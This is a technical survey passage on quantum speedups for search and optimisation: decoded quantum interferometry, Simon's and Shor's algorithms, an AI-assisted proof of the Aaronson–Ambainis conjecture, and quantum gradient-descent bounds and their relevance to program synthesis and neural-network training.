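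Branch and bound has found the best sequences up to length 66, according to *Iterative Interpolation Schedules for Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025). In numerical simulations, QAOA combined with quantum minimum finding scaled better than the best general classical heuristic. Kammerlander and colleagues note that adding layers eventually stopped helping, perhaps because of how the researchers had chosen the angles.

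### Decoded quantum interferometry

Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) may offer an exponential speedup for a narrow class of problems. It uses techniques from error correction, which restores damaged messages, to look for a candidate that satisfies as many constraints as possible.

The algorithm prepares a superposition of error patterns, each affecting at most ℓ of the m constraints. For each pattern it computes a short summary, the syndrome, which depends on how the constraints relate to the variables. It then erases the pattern but keeps the syndrome, because a leftover copy of the pattern would destroy interference. Erasing the pattern reversibly requires a decoder that can recover it from the syndrome. A quantum Fourier transform then makes the amplitudes interfere, turning the syndromes into candidate solutions, and those that satisfy many constraints are more likely to be measured.

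The number of errors that the decoder can correct determines how good the candidates are. If each constraint accepts a fraction a of the possible values and the decoder corrects errors in a fraction e = ℓ/m of the constraints, the expected fraction of satisfied constraints is

(√(e(1 − a)) + √(a(1 − e)))².

With e = 0 this equals a, the result of random guessing.

The main example is optimal polynomial intersection. Its input is a set of points, each with a list of allowed values in a finite number system, and the task is to find a polynomial with n coefficients that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. Suppose there are ten times as many points as coefficients and each list contains half of all values. The standard decoder for this problem corrects errors at up to n/2 of the 10n points, so e = 0.05, and DQI finds a polynomial that takes an allowed value at about 71.8% of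 the points. The best known classical polynomial-time method, Prange's algorithm, reaches about 55%. It chooses a polynomial that takes allowed values at n of the points, and about half of the remaining points get allowed values by chance.

The quantum figure is proven, but the advantage is relative to known classical algorithms. *On the Complexity of Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2025) shows that DQI resists one natural strategy for classical simulation, but does not rule out others. *Worst-Case Quantum Algorithm for Optimal Polynomial Intersection Beyond Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) improves the quantum result by using a decoder that returns a list of possible corrections.

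DQI helps much less with constraints that lack algebraic structure, because their codes are hard to decode. *Spin Glass Transitions Obstruct Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2025) connects DQI's failure on such problems to a change in which good solutions break up into distant clusters. Kammerlander and colleagues report a conjecture that, on generic problems, classical message-passing algorithms can match or outperform DQI with a classical decoder.

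To use DQI for program synthesis, a programmer would have to express the tests as constraints whose associated error-correcting code has an efficient decoder. There is no obvious reason to expect such a decoder when the constraints describe an interpreter's branches and memory accesses. DQI is also designed to satisfy many constraints rather than all of them, and a program that satisfies 72% of the constraints on its execution may fail every test.

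## When an exponential speedup is possible

The quantum search methods described so far mostly reduce an exponential running time to a smaller one that is still exponential. For a few problems, the speedup itself is exponential because the input contains a hidden pattern that interference can reveal.

### Simon's problem

Daniel Simon published one of the first examples in 1994. In his problem, a function f takes an n-bit string and returns another. Each input x is paired with x ⊕ s, which is x with its bits flipped wherever a fixed hidden string s has a 1. The two inputs in a pair have the same output, and different pairs have different outputs. The task is to find s with as few queries to f as possible.

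With n = 3 and s = 110, the pairs are 000 and 110, 001 and 111, 010 and 100, and 011 and 101. One run of Simon's algorithm makes a single query:

1. Apply a Hadamard gate to each of three qubits that start at 0, so that all eight strings have amplitude 1/√8.
2. Query f, which writes its output into additional qubits.
3. Measure the output. Only the two strings with that output remain, each with amplitude 1/√2.
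4. Apply the Hadamard gates to the first three qubits again and measure them.

Suppose step 3 leaves 010 and 100. The second set of Hadamard gates spreads each string over all eight outcomes. A string contributes −1/4 to an outcome if the string and the outcome both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and +1/4 otherwise.

| Outcome | From 010 | From 100 | Total amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
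| 001 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 010 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 011 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 101 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 110 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| 111 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

The surviving outcomes share an even number of 1s with s. The same four survive whichever pair step 3 leaves, so every run gives one equation about s. The outcome 001 shows that the last bit of s is 0, and 111 shows that s has an even number of 1s. Together they leave only 110 as the value of s.

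Finding s takes n − 1 independent equations, and the algorithm collects them in fewer than n + 1 runs on average. For 60-bit strings, that is about 61 queries. A classical algorithm learns s only when it queries both members of a pair. Until then, any two queries rule out at most one value of s, so for 60-bit strings it needs about a billion queries for an even chance of finding s. At n = 3, the quantum algorithm has no real advantage, because classical queries of 000, 001, 010 and 100 always determine s.

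### Shor's algorithm

Peter Shor's algorithm, also from 1994, factors a number M by finding a hidden period. When the powers a, a², a³ and so on of a chosen number a are divided by M, the remainders repeat with some period r. For M = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r = 4. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1) × (7² + 1) = 48 × 50 is a multiple of 15. The number 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For large M, computing the remainders one by one until they repeat would take far too long. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of exponents and applies a quantum Fourier transform, after which the amplitudes nearly cancel except at outcomes from which r can be calculated. The number of steps grows polynomially with the number of digits of M. In every known classical method it grows faster than any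 polynomial, though nobody has proved that a faster classical method cannot exist.

### Questions with an answer for every input

Researchers call a guarantee about the input, such as Simon's pairing, a promise. Robert Beals and colleagues showed that without a promise, when a yes-or-no question has an answer for every possible input, the number of queries a classical algorithm needs is at most a fixed power of the number a quantum algorithm needs (recounted in Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*).

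In program search, the input is a table of N pass/fail results, one for each candidate program, and a query reads one entry. Whether any program passes is well defined for every such table, so an exponential reduction in queries is impossible. Grover's algorithm reduces the number of queries quadratically.

The proof represents the quantum algorithm as a polynomial. Let x_i be 1 if program i passes and 0 if it fails. A query multiplies the amplitude of program i by 1 − 2x_i, which flips the sign if the program passes. After T queries, every amplitude is a polynomial of degree at most T in the x_i. Probabilities are squared amplitudes, so the probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. If the question has an answer for every table, this polynomial must be close to 0 or 1 on every table, and Beals and colleagues showed that a few classical queries are then enough. Under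 a promise, the polynomial can take any value from 0 to 1 on tables that break the promise, so the proof does not rule out algorithms like Simon's.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Simon's promise excludes almost every function. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a mild promise, one that a good share of all inputs satisfy, could not allow an exponential speedup. They reduced the question to a statement about polynomials.

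David Turturean of the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 with a research system that ran instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) reports that the system wrote its first complete proof on the third day of the run. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem.

The theorem concerns any polynomial p of degree at most d whose value lies between 0 and 1 for every string of n bits. Its variance, Var(p), is the average squared distance of p from its mean over random inputs. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in p when that bit flips. The theorem guarantees a bit with influence at least

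c × Var(p)^(5/2) / d^6,

where c is about 0.0025. The number of bits n does not appear. Earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially with d.

The theorem's bound must depend on the degree, as the majority function shows. Flipping one of n bits changes the majority only if the others are exactly tied, which has probability at most 1/√n. Every bit therefore has little influence when n is large, although the variance stays at 1/4. By the theorem, no low-degree polynomial can combine this variance with such small influences, so a quantum algorithm for majority needs more and more queries as n grows.

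The theorem leads to a classical simulation of any quantum algorithm that answers yes or no:

1. Work out the polynomial p that gives the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes. This takes no queries.
2. Query the most influential bit and substitute its value into p.
3. Repeat step 2 until the variance of p is very small.
4. Return the average value of what remains of p.

The influences of all the bits add up to at most 2T, and each query lowers the expected remaining total by the influence of the bit it reads, so the loop ends soon on most inputs. Turturean bounds the number of queries by (4T)^8 × ε^(−14) × δ^(−8) for an estimate within ε of the true probability on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

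This is polynomial but enormous. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 7 × 10^34, which is more than the number of 115-bit programs, so reading the whole table would take fewer queries for programs of that length or shorter. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gives a considerably better bound for yes-or-no problems whose promise holds for a fraction δ of all inputs. If a quantum algorithm solves such a problem with Q queries, a classical one gives the right answer on all but a fraction ε of the inputs that satisfy the promise, using on the order of Q^6/(εδ)² queries. For Q = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 10^10 times a constant.

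### Why some bit must be influential

In their exposition, Blanc and colleagues base the proof on certificates. An ordinary certificate is a set of bits that settles the answer. One passing verdict certifies that some program passes, but certifying that none does requires all N verdicts.

A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight instead. For a yes-or-no function, any input with the opposite answer must differ from the given input in bits whose weights total at least 1. The certificate's size is the sum of all the weights. For example, if all n bits are 1, more than half must change to alter the majority, so a weight of 2/n on each bit is enough and the size is only 2.

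For a polynomial p, the weights of the bits where two inputs differ must add up to at least the difference in p between those inputs. Agarwal and Ben-David showed earlier that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has a certificate of total weight at most proportional to d² at every input. The proof uses the degree only through this bound.

The next step chooses a threshold t and replaces p with the question "is p greater than t?". Dividing the old weights by the distance between p and t gives certificates for the new question. These certificates become very large for inputs where p is close to t, which is why earlier methods based on the largest certificate size failed.

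The new proof uses an inequality that averages over the costs. For any non-constant yes-or-no function, the largest influence is at least 4 × A × B. A is the average of 1/cost over all inputs, with no-inputs counted as zero, and B is the same average with yes-inputs counted as zero instead. A few very high-cost certificates hardly lower these averages. Averaging over suitable thresholds then extends the result to p.

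To prove the inequality, Blanc and colleagues compare a random yes-input x with a random no-input y. For each bit on which x and y differ, they multiply its weight in x's certificate by its weight in y's, then add up the products. If the sum is small, the bits with large weight in y's certificate have little weight in x's. Changing any combination of these bits in x to their values in y then leaves the answer yes.

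The central lemma assigns to each such pair a yes-input z that agrees with y on those heavy bits. Since z and y have different answers, y's weights on the bits where they differ must add up to at least 1. These bits are all light, so there must be many of them. The lemma also ensures that, for each bit, the probability that z and y differ there is at most a quarter of that bit's influence. Since z and y differ on many bits, the total influence must be large.

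The difficult part is choosing z for all pairs at once. The proof uses a determinant whose signed terms correspond to permutations of the yes-inputs. Many terms cancel, and a suitable surviving term gives a permutation that satisfies both conditions.

The inequality depends on the certificates for both answers. Suppose we divide the programs into groups and ask whether every program in at least one group passes. With groups of the right size, the answer is yes for about half of all random tables, and the verdicts of one group are enough to prove it. Yet no single verdict has much influence. This is consistent with the inequality because proving a no requires a failing program from every group. Lovett and Zhang had conjectured a bound that used the certificates for only one answer, and examples of this kind disproved it.

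### What the theorem does not cover

As Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the theorem limits how often an algorithm reads its input, not its total computing time. The classical simulation can compute for any length of time between queries, and finding the most influential of 2^60 bits could take longer than reading them all. In factoring, for example, reading a 2,048-bit number takes 2,048 queries, and all the difficulty lies in the computation that follows.

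Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that the proof does not affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of physics and chemistry. It rules out only a type of speedup that most researchers already thought impossible. Aaronson was replying to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who declared after the announcement that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead.

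The theorem also does little to limit quantum speedups on rare, structured inputs. Of the 16.8 million functions from three-bit strings to three-bit strings, 11,760 satisfy Simon's promise, or about 1 in 1,400. For ten-bit strings, the share is about 1 in 10^1,600. The bound of Huffstutler and colleagues grows as 1/δ², so it allows an exponential quantum advantage when δ is this small.

Random verdict tables in which half the programs pass are a poor model of program search, where passing programs are rare. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conjecture is equivalent to versions in which any fixed share of the bits are 1. Turturean's proof therefore also covers random tables in which, say, 1% of programs pass. It does not directly cover a share that shrinks towards zero as programs get longer, which is the usual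 case in synthesis. But if the few passing programs are at random positions, the square-root bound on unstructured search already limits how fast a quantum computer can find one.

### A search problem with an exponential advantage

Search problems can behave differently from yes-or-no questions, even on random inputs. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry proved this in 2022 with a problem based on a random oracle, a table of random bits that both quantum and classical computers can query. For each of n positions, the table randomly marks each symbol of a very large alphabet as accepted or rejected. A solution is a string of n symbols, each accepted at its position. The string must also belong to a particular error-correcting code, a set of strings whose symbols obey algebraic rules.

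Without the code, the problem would be easy, because a solver could find an accepted symbol for each position in about two tries. The code prevents a solver from choosing the symbols independently, since changing one forces changes in many others. With 60 positions, a random codeword has a 1 in 2^60 chance of being a solution. More sophisticated classical methods also need exponentially many queries, because only a limited number of codewords consist mostly of symbols that the solver has already looked up.

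For each position, a quantum computer can prepare a superposition of the accepted symbols, which takes few queries because half of all symbols are accepted. A Fourier transform turns the result into a superposition of error patterns that leave about half the positions unchanged. The algorithm adds these errors to the codewords of a related code, and a decoder recovers the error pattern so that the computer can erase it, much as in decoded quantum interferometry. Another Fourier transform then produces a superposition of codewords, almost all of which are solutions. The number of queries is polynomial in n.

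Program search lacks both features that this algorithm uses. In Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem, each symbol is accepted or rejected independently of the others, and the rules that link the symbols were chosen to have an efficient decoder. Program tests check whole programs, not single instructions. An instruction that is right in one program may be wrong in another, so the algorithm would have no superposition of "accepted instructions" to start from. If the oracle accepted or rejected whole strings at random instead of single symbols, the task would become unstructured search, with at most a quadratic speedup.

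### What this means for program search

Real verdict tables are far from random. Programs that differ only in instructions they never run get the same verdict, and programs with the same faulty beginning often all fail. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem therefore does not rule out a large quantum speedup for program search, but no known structure of program spaces supports one. Classical solvers already exploit shared beginnings, which do not form a hidden period.

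Simon's algorithm shows how demanding the requirement is. Suppose that flipping a certain set of bits, s, never changes whether a 60-bit program passes the sorting tests, and that only two programs pass. Nearly every measurement in step 3 gives "fail" and leaves all but those two programs in superposition. After the final Hadamard gates, measurement almost always gives the all-zero string, which reveals nothing about s. The chance of any other outcome is about 4 in 2^60.

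Using the programs' outputs, rather than just whether they pass, would give the algorithm more information, although many unrelated programs produce the same output. Even then, finding s would only halve the number of candidates, because the search could skip one member of each pair, and it would still have to find a passing program among the rest. Reducing a 60-bit search to a 20-bit one would take 40 independent patterns of this kind, and a language with that much redundancy would be a poor choice for the search.

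Some individual specifications contain a pattern that a quantum computer can exploit. For example, if a program must print two factors of a given 2,048-bit number, a large enough quantum computer can find the factors with Shor's algorithm, and writing a program that prints them is then trivial. This works because someone recognises the factoring problem in the specification, and it does not help with sorting.

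### NP-complete problems

An efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems could find a passing program for any checker that runs in polynomial time, even if the problem had no special pattern. Complexity theorists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

The square-root bound means the algorithm would have to use the checker's code, and do so for every possible checker. Shor's algorithm exploits a regularity that comes from arithmetic, and there is no sign that all NP-complete problems share a similar one. Blanc and colleagues note that decades of effort have produced no efficient algorithm for these problems, quantum or classical.

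Factoring is also unlikely to be NP-complete. The list of M's prime factors is a short proof of the answer to "does M have a factor between 2 and k?", whether that answer is yes or no. NP-complete problems have short proofs for yes, but researchers do not expect them to have short proofs for no. In program search, for example, there is generally no quick way to show that none of 2^60 programs passes. So an efficient factoring algorithm probably does not lead to one for program search.

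No one has proved that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) report speculation about unpublished breakthroughs, but no published result settles the question.

Aaronson put the chance that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it slightly after they proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The claim that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently is stronger than P ≠ NP, so it cannot be more likely.

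The refutation itself offers no practical help with synthesis. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

If an efficient quantum algorithm existed, it would only need to answer yes or no. To find a 60-bit sorting program, a programmer would first ask whether any program passes, and then whether a passing program starts with 0. If not, it must start with 1. Settling each bit in turn this way takes 61 questions, including the first. Asking first about 1-bit programs, then 2-bit programs and so on would find the shortest program that passes.

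The same algorithm could search for inputs on which the program fails, if a fast procedure can check the output for any one input. The programmer would add each failing input to the tests and search again. For sorting, this could continue until no list up to a chosen length gave a wrong result.

Training could work similarly, by asking whether any setting of the weights brings the loss below a threshold. A polynomial-time method could still be impractical. A model with a billion 16-bit weights would take about 16 billion questions, each about a checker that performs some 10^15 multiplications. If the time per question grew as the square of the number of multiplications, a single answer would take around 10^30 steps.

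## Training a model by gradient descent

Even a small network has too many possible weight settings to try them all. With 1,000 weights of one bit each, there are 2^1000 settings, and Grover's algorithm would still need about 2^500 rounds. Developers instead let the weights vary continuously, which gives the error a slope for each weight, and follow those slopes downhill in small steps. A few thousand to a few million steps usually lead to a good setting. To speed up training, a quantum computer would have to make each step faster or reduce the number of steps.

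The gradient is the list of all these slopes. Gradient descent updates every weight at once:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η is a small positive number. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for large models, each gradient comes from a small random batch of training examples, so it is a noisy estimate of the true gradient.

The sorting example has no gradient because a bit of a program can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. Flipping one bit of a candidate program also usually leaves the number of passed tests at zero. Gradients help program search only indirectly, when they are used to train a language model that proposes programs.

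### Jordan's gradient algorithm

The simplest way to estimate a gradient numerically is to evaluate the loss at the current weights and then again after nudging each weight in turn. For d weights, this takes d + 1 evaluations. Jordan, in *Fast Quantum Algorithm for Numerical Gradient Estimation*, showed that a quantum computer needs only one, whatever the value of d:

1. Give each weight a register of qubits that holds a small offset from its current value, and put every register into an equal superposition of offsets.
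2. Evaluate the loss once on this superposition, so that each amplitude rotates in the complex plane by an angle proportional to the loss.
3. Apply a quantum Fourier transform to each register and measure it.

In a small enough region the loss is nearly linear, so its change is approximately the sum of each weight's offset times its slope. The rotation therefore splits into a separate rotation for each register, which grows in proportion to the offset at a rate set by the slope. The Fourier transform turns this rate into a number. Suppose there are two weights, each with offsets 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each unit of offset turns the amplitude by 90° for the first weight and 180° for the second. The amplitudes in the first register then point to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the measurement gives 1. In the second register they point to 0°, 180°, 0° and 180°, and the measurement gives 2. These are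 the two slopes, in quarter turns per unit of offset.

The single evaluation has to be more precise when the model has more weights. Curvature makes the result less accurate, and to keep that error constant, the region over which the loss is evaluated has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. The region for a billion weights is about 30,000 times smaller than for one, so the circuit must calculate the loss to about 15 more bits.

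### Why backpropagation removes most of the gain

Classical training calculates slopes by backpropagation instead of estimating them by nudging weights. Backpropagation runs the loss calculation once, keeps the intermediate values, and then goes through the operations in reverse to work out how the loss depends on each value. For the loss (w × x − y)² with w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5, the forward pass gives a product of 6, an error of 1 and a loss of 1. In the backward pass, the loss changes by 2 per unit of error, the error by 1 per unit of the product, and the product by 3 per unit of w, so the slope for w is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. In a large network, the weights share most of these backward calculations, so a single backward pass gives all the slopes.

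For calculations made up of additions and multiplications, computing the whole gradient takes at most five times as many operations as computing the function itself, according to a theorem cited in *No quantum speedup over gradient descent for non-smooth convex optimization* (Garg, Kothari and colleagues, 2020). For neural networks the factor is usually about three. Jordan's algorithm therefore reduces the work by a factor of a billion compared with nudging a billion weights one at a time, but by at most a factor of about five compared with backpropagation. Running the loss calculation backwards to clear the scratch qubits halves that saving, and quantum gates are far slower than classical ones.

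Jordan's algorithm keeps its full advantage when nobody can differentiate the loss calculation. But a quantum computer needs that calculation as an explicit circuit, and an explicit arithmetic circuit can usually be differentiated.

### Can a quantum computer take fewer steps?

Garg and colleagues studied this question for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no misleading local minima, though they may have corners. The algorithm can query the function's value and slope at any point. If the slope never exceeds G and the search starts at distance R from the minimum, gradient descent gets within ε of the lowest value after (GR/ε)² queries. With G = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 queries, however many weights there are.

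No classical algorithm can do better when the number of weights is large, but the functions used to prove this are easier for a quantum computer. Each function's value is the largest of the numbers ±x₁, ±x₂ and so on, where the signs are unknown. A classical query reveals roughly one sign, whereas a quantum algorithm extracts a little information about many signs at once and needs about 100 queries instead of 10,000. Garg and colleagues constructed harder functions for which nearly every point in a superposition gets the same uninformative answer. A quantum computer also needs on the order of (GR/ε)² queries for these functions. They have about (GR/ε)⁴ dimensions, or 100 million in the example, so the theorem does not rule out speedups in low dimensions.

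Zhang and Li (2022), in *Quantum Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points of Nonconvex Functions*, extended this to functions with many valleys. Finding the lowest point of such a function is NP-hard in general, so they considered the easier goal of reaching a point where the slope is below ε. A simple function shows why superposition does not help:

f(x) = ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)² + ½(x₂ − x₃)² + …

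If all coordinates start at 0, the function slopes only along x₁. Once x₁ has moved, the function also slopes along x₂, then x₃, and so on. Every coordinate is 1 at the minimum, so the algorithm has to find them one after another. In the actual proof, the coordinates are unknown directions in a space with many dimensions, and the function is flat near zero, so random guesses do not reveal later directions early. Zhang and Li proved that a quantum computer needs as many queries as a classical one, up to a constant factor, with either exact or noisy gradients.

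Quantum computers have an advantage when an algorithm can query only function values. Using quantum gradient estimation, they can minimise a convex function of n variables to high accuracy with about n queries, compared with about n² for the best classical algorithm. The best lower bound on the number of quantum queries was √n, which left open a larger speedup, until two papers in September 2026 raised it to about n. Childs (2026), in *Quantum lower bounds for convex optimization and real matrix-vector query problems*, credits AI systems with most of the work on the proofs. If the algorithm can also query gradients, a classical computer needs only about n queries too, and the quantum advantage shrinks to at most a logarithmic factor.

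Augustino, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) obtained the same result with a related argument in *Near-Optimal Quantum Lower Bounds for Convex Optimization via Fourier Rank*. A hidden matrix describes the curvature of a smooth bowl, and each gradient query multiplies this matrix by a vector. After T queries, the probability of any outcome is a sum of waves in the matrix entries. The frequencies of each wave form a second matrix of rank at most 2T, meaning at most 2T independent rows. If 2T is less than n, a mirror reflection can leave the wave unchanged but reverse the sign of the hidden matrix's determinant, a single number calculated from its entries. Averaged over random hidden matrices, the algorithm's guess of that sign is then no better than a coin toss. An accurate optimiser could guess the sign more reliably, so it must make on the order of n queries.

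They also proved a lower bound of about √κ gradient queries, when n is large, for bowl-shaped functions whose largest curvature is κ times the smallest. Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, a classical method from 1983, matches this bound to within a logarithmic factor.

### Noisy gradients and saddle points

A quantum computer can reduce the number of queries needed for training when gradients are noisy and the model has few weights. *Quantum speedups for stochastic optimization* (Sidford and Zhang, 2023) replaces the averaging of random samples with quantum mean estimation, which needs fewer samples for the same accuracy in low dimensions. To get within ε of the minimum of a convex function, SGD takes about 1/ε² queries, the classical optimum, while one of the paper's quantum algorithms takes about d^1.5/ε, where d is the number of weights. With 10 weights and ε = 0.0001, that is about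 320,000 queries instead of 100 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The quantum advantage disappears as the number of weights, d, grows. For functions with many valleys, the quantum method takes about √d/ε³ queries to find a point with slope below ε, compared with 1/ε⁴ classically, so it needs fewer queries only if d is less than 1/ε². For a billion weights, ε must be below about 0.00003, where the classical bound is already 10^18 queries. Training runs typically take around a million steps or fewer, which is far below that number.

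Gradient descent can also slow down at saddle points, where the slope is zero but the function still falls in some directions, as at a mountain pass. Classical methods escape by adding a small random push. *Quantum Algorithms for Escaping from Saddle Points* (Zhang, Leng and Li, 2020) replaces the push with a simulated quantum wave, which spreads exponentially fast in the directions where the function curves downwards. Measuring the wave's position gives the new weights. This reduces the number of queries from about log⁶(d)/ε^1.75 to log²(d)/ε^1.75, where d is the number of weights and ε is the target precision. The quantum method also scaled better in numerical experiments with 10 to 1,000 dimensions.

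The quantum algorithm's advantage depends on what a classical query may return. Some classical methods need only about log(d)/ε^1.75 queries if each query returns the product of the matrix of second derivatives and a vector. Backpropagation can compute this product in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute a gradient. The quantum algorithm has no advantage over these methods.

| Task | Classical queries | Quantum queries | Source |
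|---|---|---|---|
| Convex with corners, many dimensions | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | Garg and colleagues |
| Convex, function values only | d² | d | Childs |
| Convex, noisy gradients | 1/ε² | d^1.5/ε | Sidford and Zhang |
| Small slope, noisy gradients, many dimensions | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ | Zhang and Li |
| Small slope, noisy gradients, few dimensions | 1/ε⁴ | √d/ε³ | Sidford and Zhang |
| Escape from saddle points | log⁶(d)/ε^1.75 | log²(d)/ε^1.75 | Zhang and colleagues |

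Deep networks meet only some of the assumptions behind these results. Their losses are not convex, and many networks use functions with corners, which violates the smoothness conditions in the results on small slopes and saddle points. The lower bounds also concern the hardest functions in each class, and real training losses are probably easier for both quantum and classical computers. The theorems therefore leave open whether quantum computers can speed up the training of deep networks. But they rule out a general speedup that relies only on gradients, so a proposal for large models has to identify some further property of training that it exploits.

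### Tunnelling out of a valley

Quantum tunnelling, in which a quantum particle passes through a barrier instead of climbing over it, is one candidate for speeding up training. The time SGD takes to leave a valley grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. The time a quantum tunnelling walk takes also depends on the barrier's width, so tunnelling is better suited to tall, thin barriers. *Non-Convex Optimization via Quantum Tunneling Search on a Photonic Chip* (2026) cites a proof that the walk needs exponentially fewer queries than classical methods on a special family of landscapes with two valleys. The walk has to start in the lowest-energy quantum state of the first valley, and without such prior information even a quantum algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries.

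A better classical method can also escape a valley much faster. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent*, studied a method that conserves energy as it moves, like a ball rolling without friction. For one-dimensional functions with two valleys, they proved that the classical version crosses the barrier exponentially faster than SGD. The quantum version is exponentially faster than the tunnelling walk, and for tall barriers it is also faster than the new classical method. Nobody has shown that the loss of a large network consists of barriers like these.

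### A proposal for large models

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a quantum algorithm for gradient descent. For T training steps on a model with n weights, its running time grows as T or T² times a power of log n, while ordinary training takes time proportional to T × n.

The algorithm first turns training into a linear problem. Suppose there is a single weight u, and each step replaces it with 0.9u + 0.1u². The method treats u² as a second variable, so the rule for u becomes linear. The new value of u² is 0.81u² + 0.18u³ + 0.01u⁴, which needs more variables for u³ and u⁴. The method drops powers above some limit. If u = 0.1, dropping u³ and u⁴ gives 0.0081 for the new u² instead of 0.00828. With many weights, the variables also include all products of two or more weights, up to the same limit.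 A million weights with products of up to three give about 10^18 variables per step, but 67 qubits have enough amplitudes to hold them all for 100 steps. A quantum algorithm for linear equations then solves for all the steps at once.

The speedup requires training to be dissipative and the model to be sparse. Training is dissipative if the loss curves upwards in the relevant directions, so that errors from the dropped terms shrink instead of growing. The model is sparse if each update depends on only a few terms and the number of nonzero weights stays small as the model grows. Otherwise, loading the weights and reading them out would take too long.

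Liu and colleagues tested these conditions on classical computers, without running the quantum algorithm. They pretrained an image classifier with 7 million weights, kept the largest 10% of the weights and continued training. Their estimate of the error first fell and then grew exponentially, so they proposed reading out the weights and reloading them every 100 steps. Doing this temporarily lowered the model's accuracy. The estimate ignored curvatures close to zero, which were extremely common. For a second model with 103 million weights, they examined the curvature only once, right after removing 90% of the weights.

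Keeping 10% of the weights does not satisfy the sparsity condition for large models, because 10% of a billion is still 100 million. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, found that at this ratio the quantum method never overtakes classical training. They also calculated the break-even point under the much more favourable assumption that only 100 weights are nonzero, whatever the size of the model:

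| What the comparison includes | Weights at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Only solving the linear equations | about 10^3 | about 10^9 seconds |
| Also loading and readout | about 10^6 | about 10^19 seconds |
| The whole process, compared with ordinary SGD | about 10^21 | over 10^20 seconds |

The first two rows compare the quantum algorithm with a classical solver for the same linear equations, which is much slower than SGD. The last row compares the quantum algorithm with SGD, which developers actually use to train models. Setting up the equations requires computing at least one gradient, which takes time proportional to the number of weights. In the calculation by Wolf and colleagues, SGD computes 100 gradients for 100 steps and the quantum method computes one. The quantum method could therefore be at most about 100 times faster over those steps, even if the rest of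 its work took no time.

The break-even times are uncertain. Wolf and colleagues assumed very fast quantum gates and a single classical processor that performs a billion operations per second, far slower than a modern training cluster. Both assumptions favor the quantum computer, but they also used an older quantum solver than the one Liu and colleagues had in mind, because it was the only one with a detailed resource estimate. A better solver would still need the gradient. Avoiding that need would require a loss with a compact formula from which a circuit could generate the required terms on demand, and ordinary neural networks have no known formula of this kind.

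Other proposals use quantum subroutines to reproduce the calculations of a given network, such as a transformer, the design behind most language models. The review *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) explains that their speedups depend on QRAM and on how much output the user needs. Researchers have also started putting small quantum circuits inside language models. *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) replaces transformer blocks in a 30-billion-parameter model. This changes the model instead of speeding up gradient descent, so the test is whether the quantum part works better than a classical part that is equally easy to run.

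### Models that are quantum circuits

In a variational quantum model, the adjustable parameters are the angles of gates in a quantum circuit. The circuit takes in a data point, applies the gates and produces a measurement result. The loss depends on the average result over many runs. A classical computer then adjusts the angles, usually by gradient descent.

For common types of gate, the slope for an angle θ is half the difference between the average results at θ + 90° and θ − 90°. For example, if a qubit's average result is cos θ, this gives exactly −sin θ. But the rule requires running the circuit at two settings for each angle. With a million angles and 10,000 runs per setting, one gradient takes 20 billion runs.

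Backpropagation avoids this cost in classical networks by storing and reusing intermediate values. This is harder in a quantum circuit because measuring its intermediate state disturbs it. *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (2023) proves that quantum models cannot match the efficiency of backpropagation without access to several copies of a state at once. With such copies, an algorithm can use quantum resources as efficiently as backpropagation scales, but making its classical computation efficient remains an open problem.

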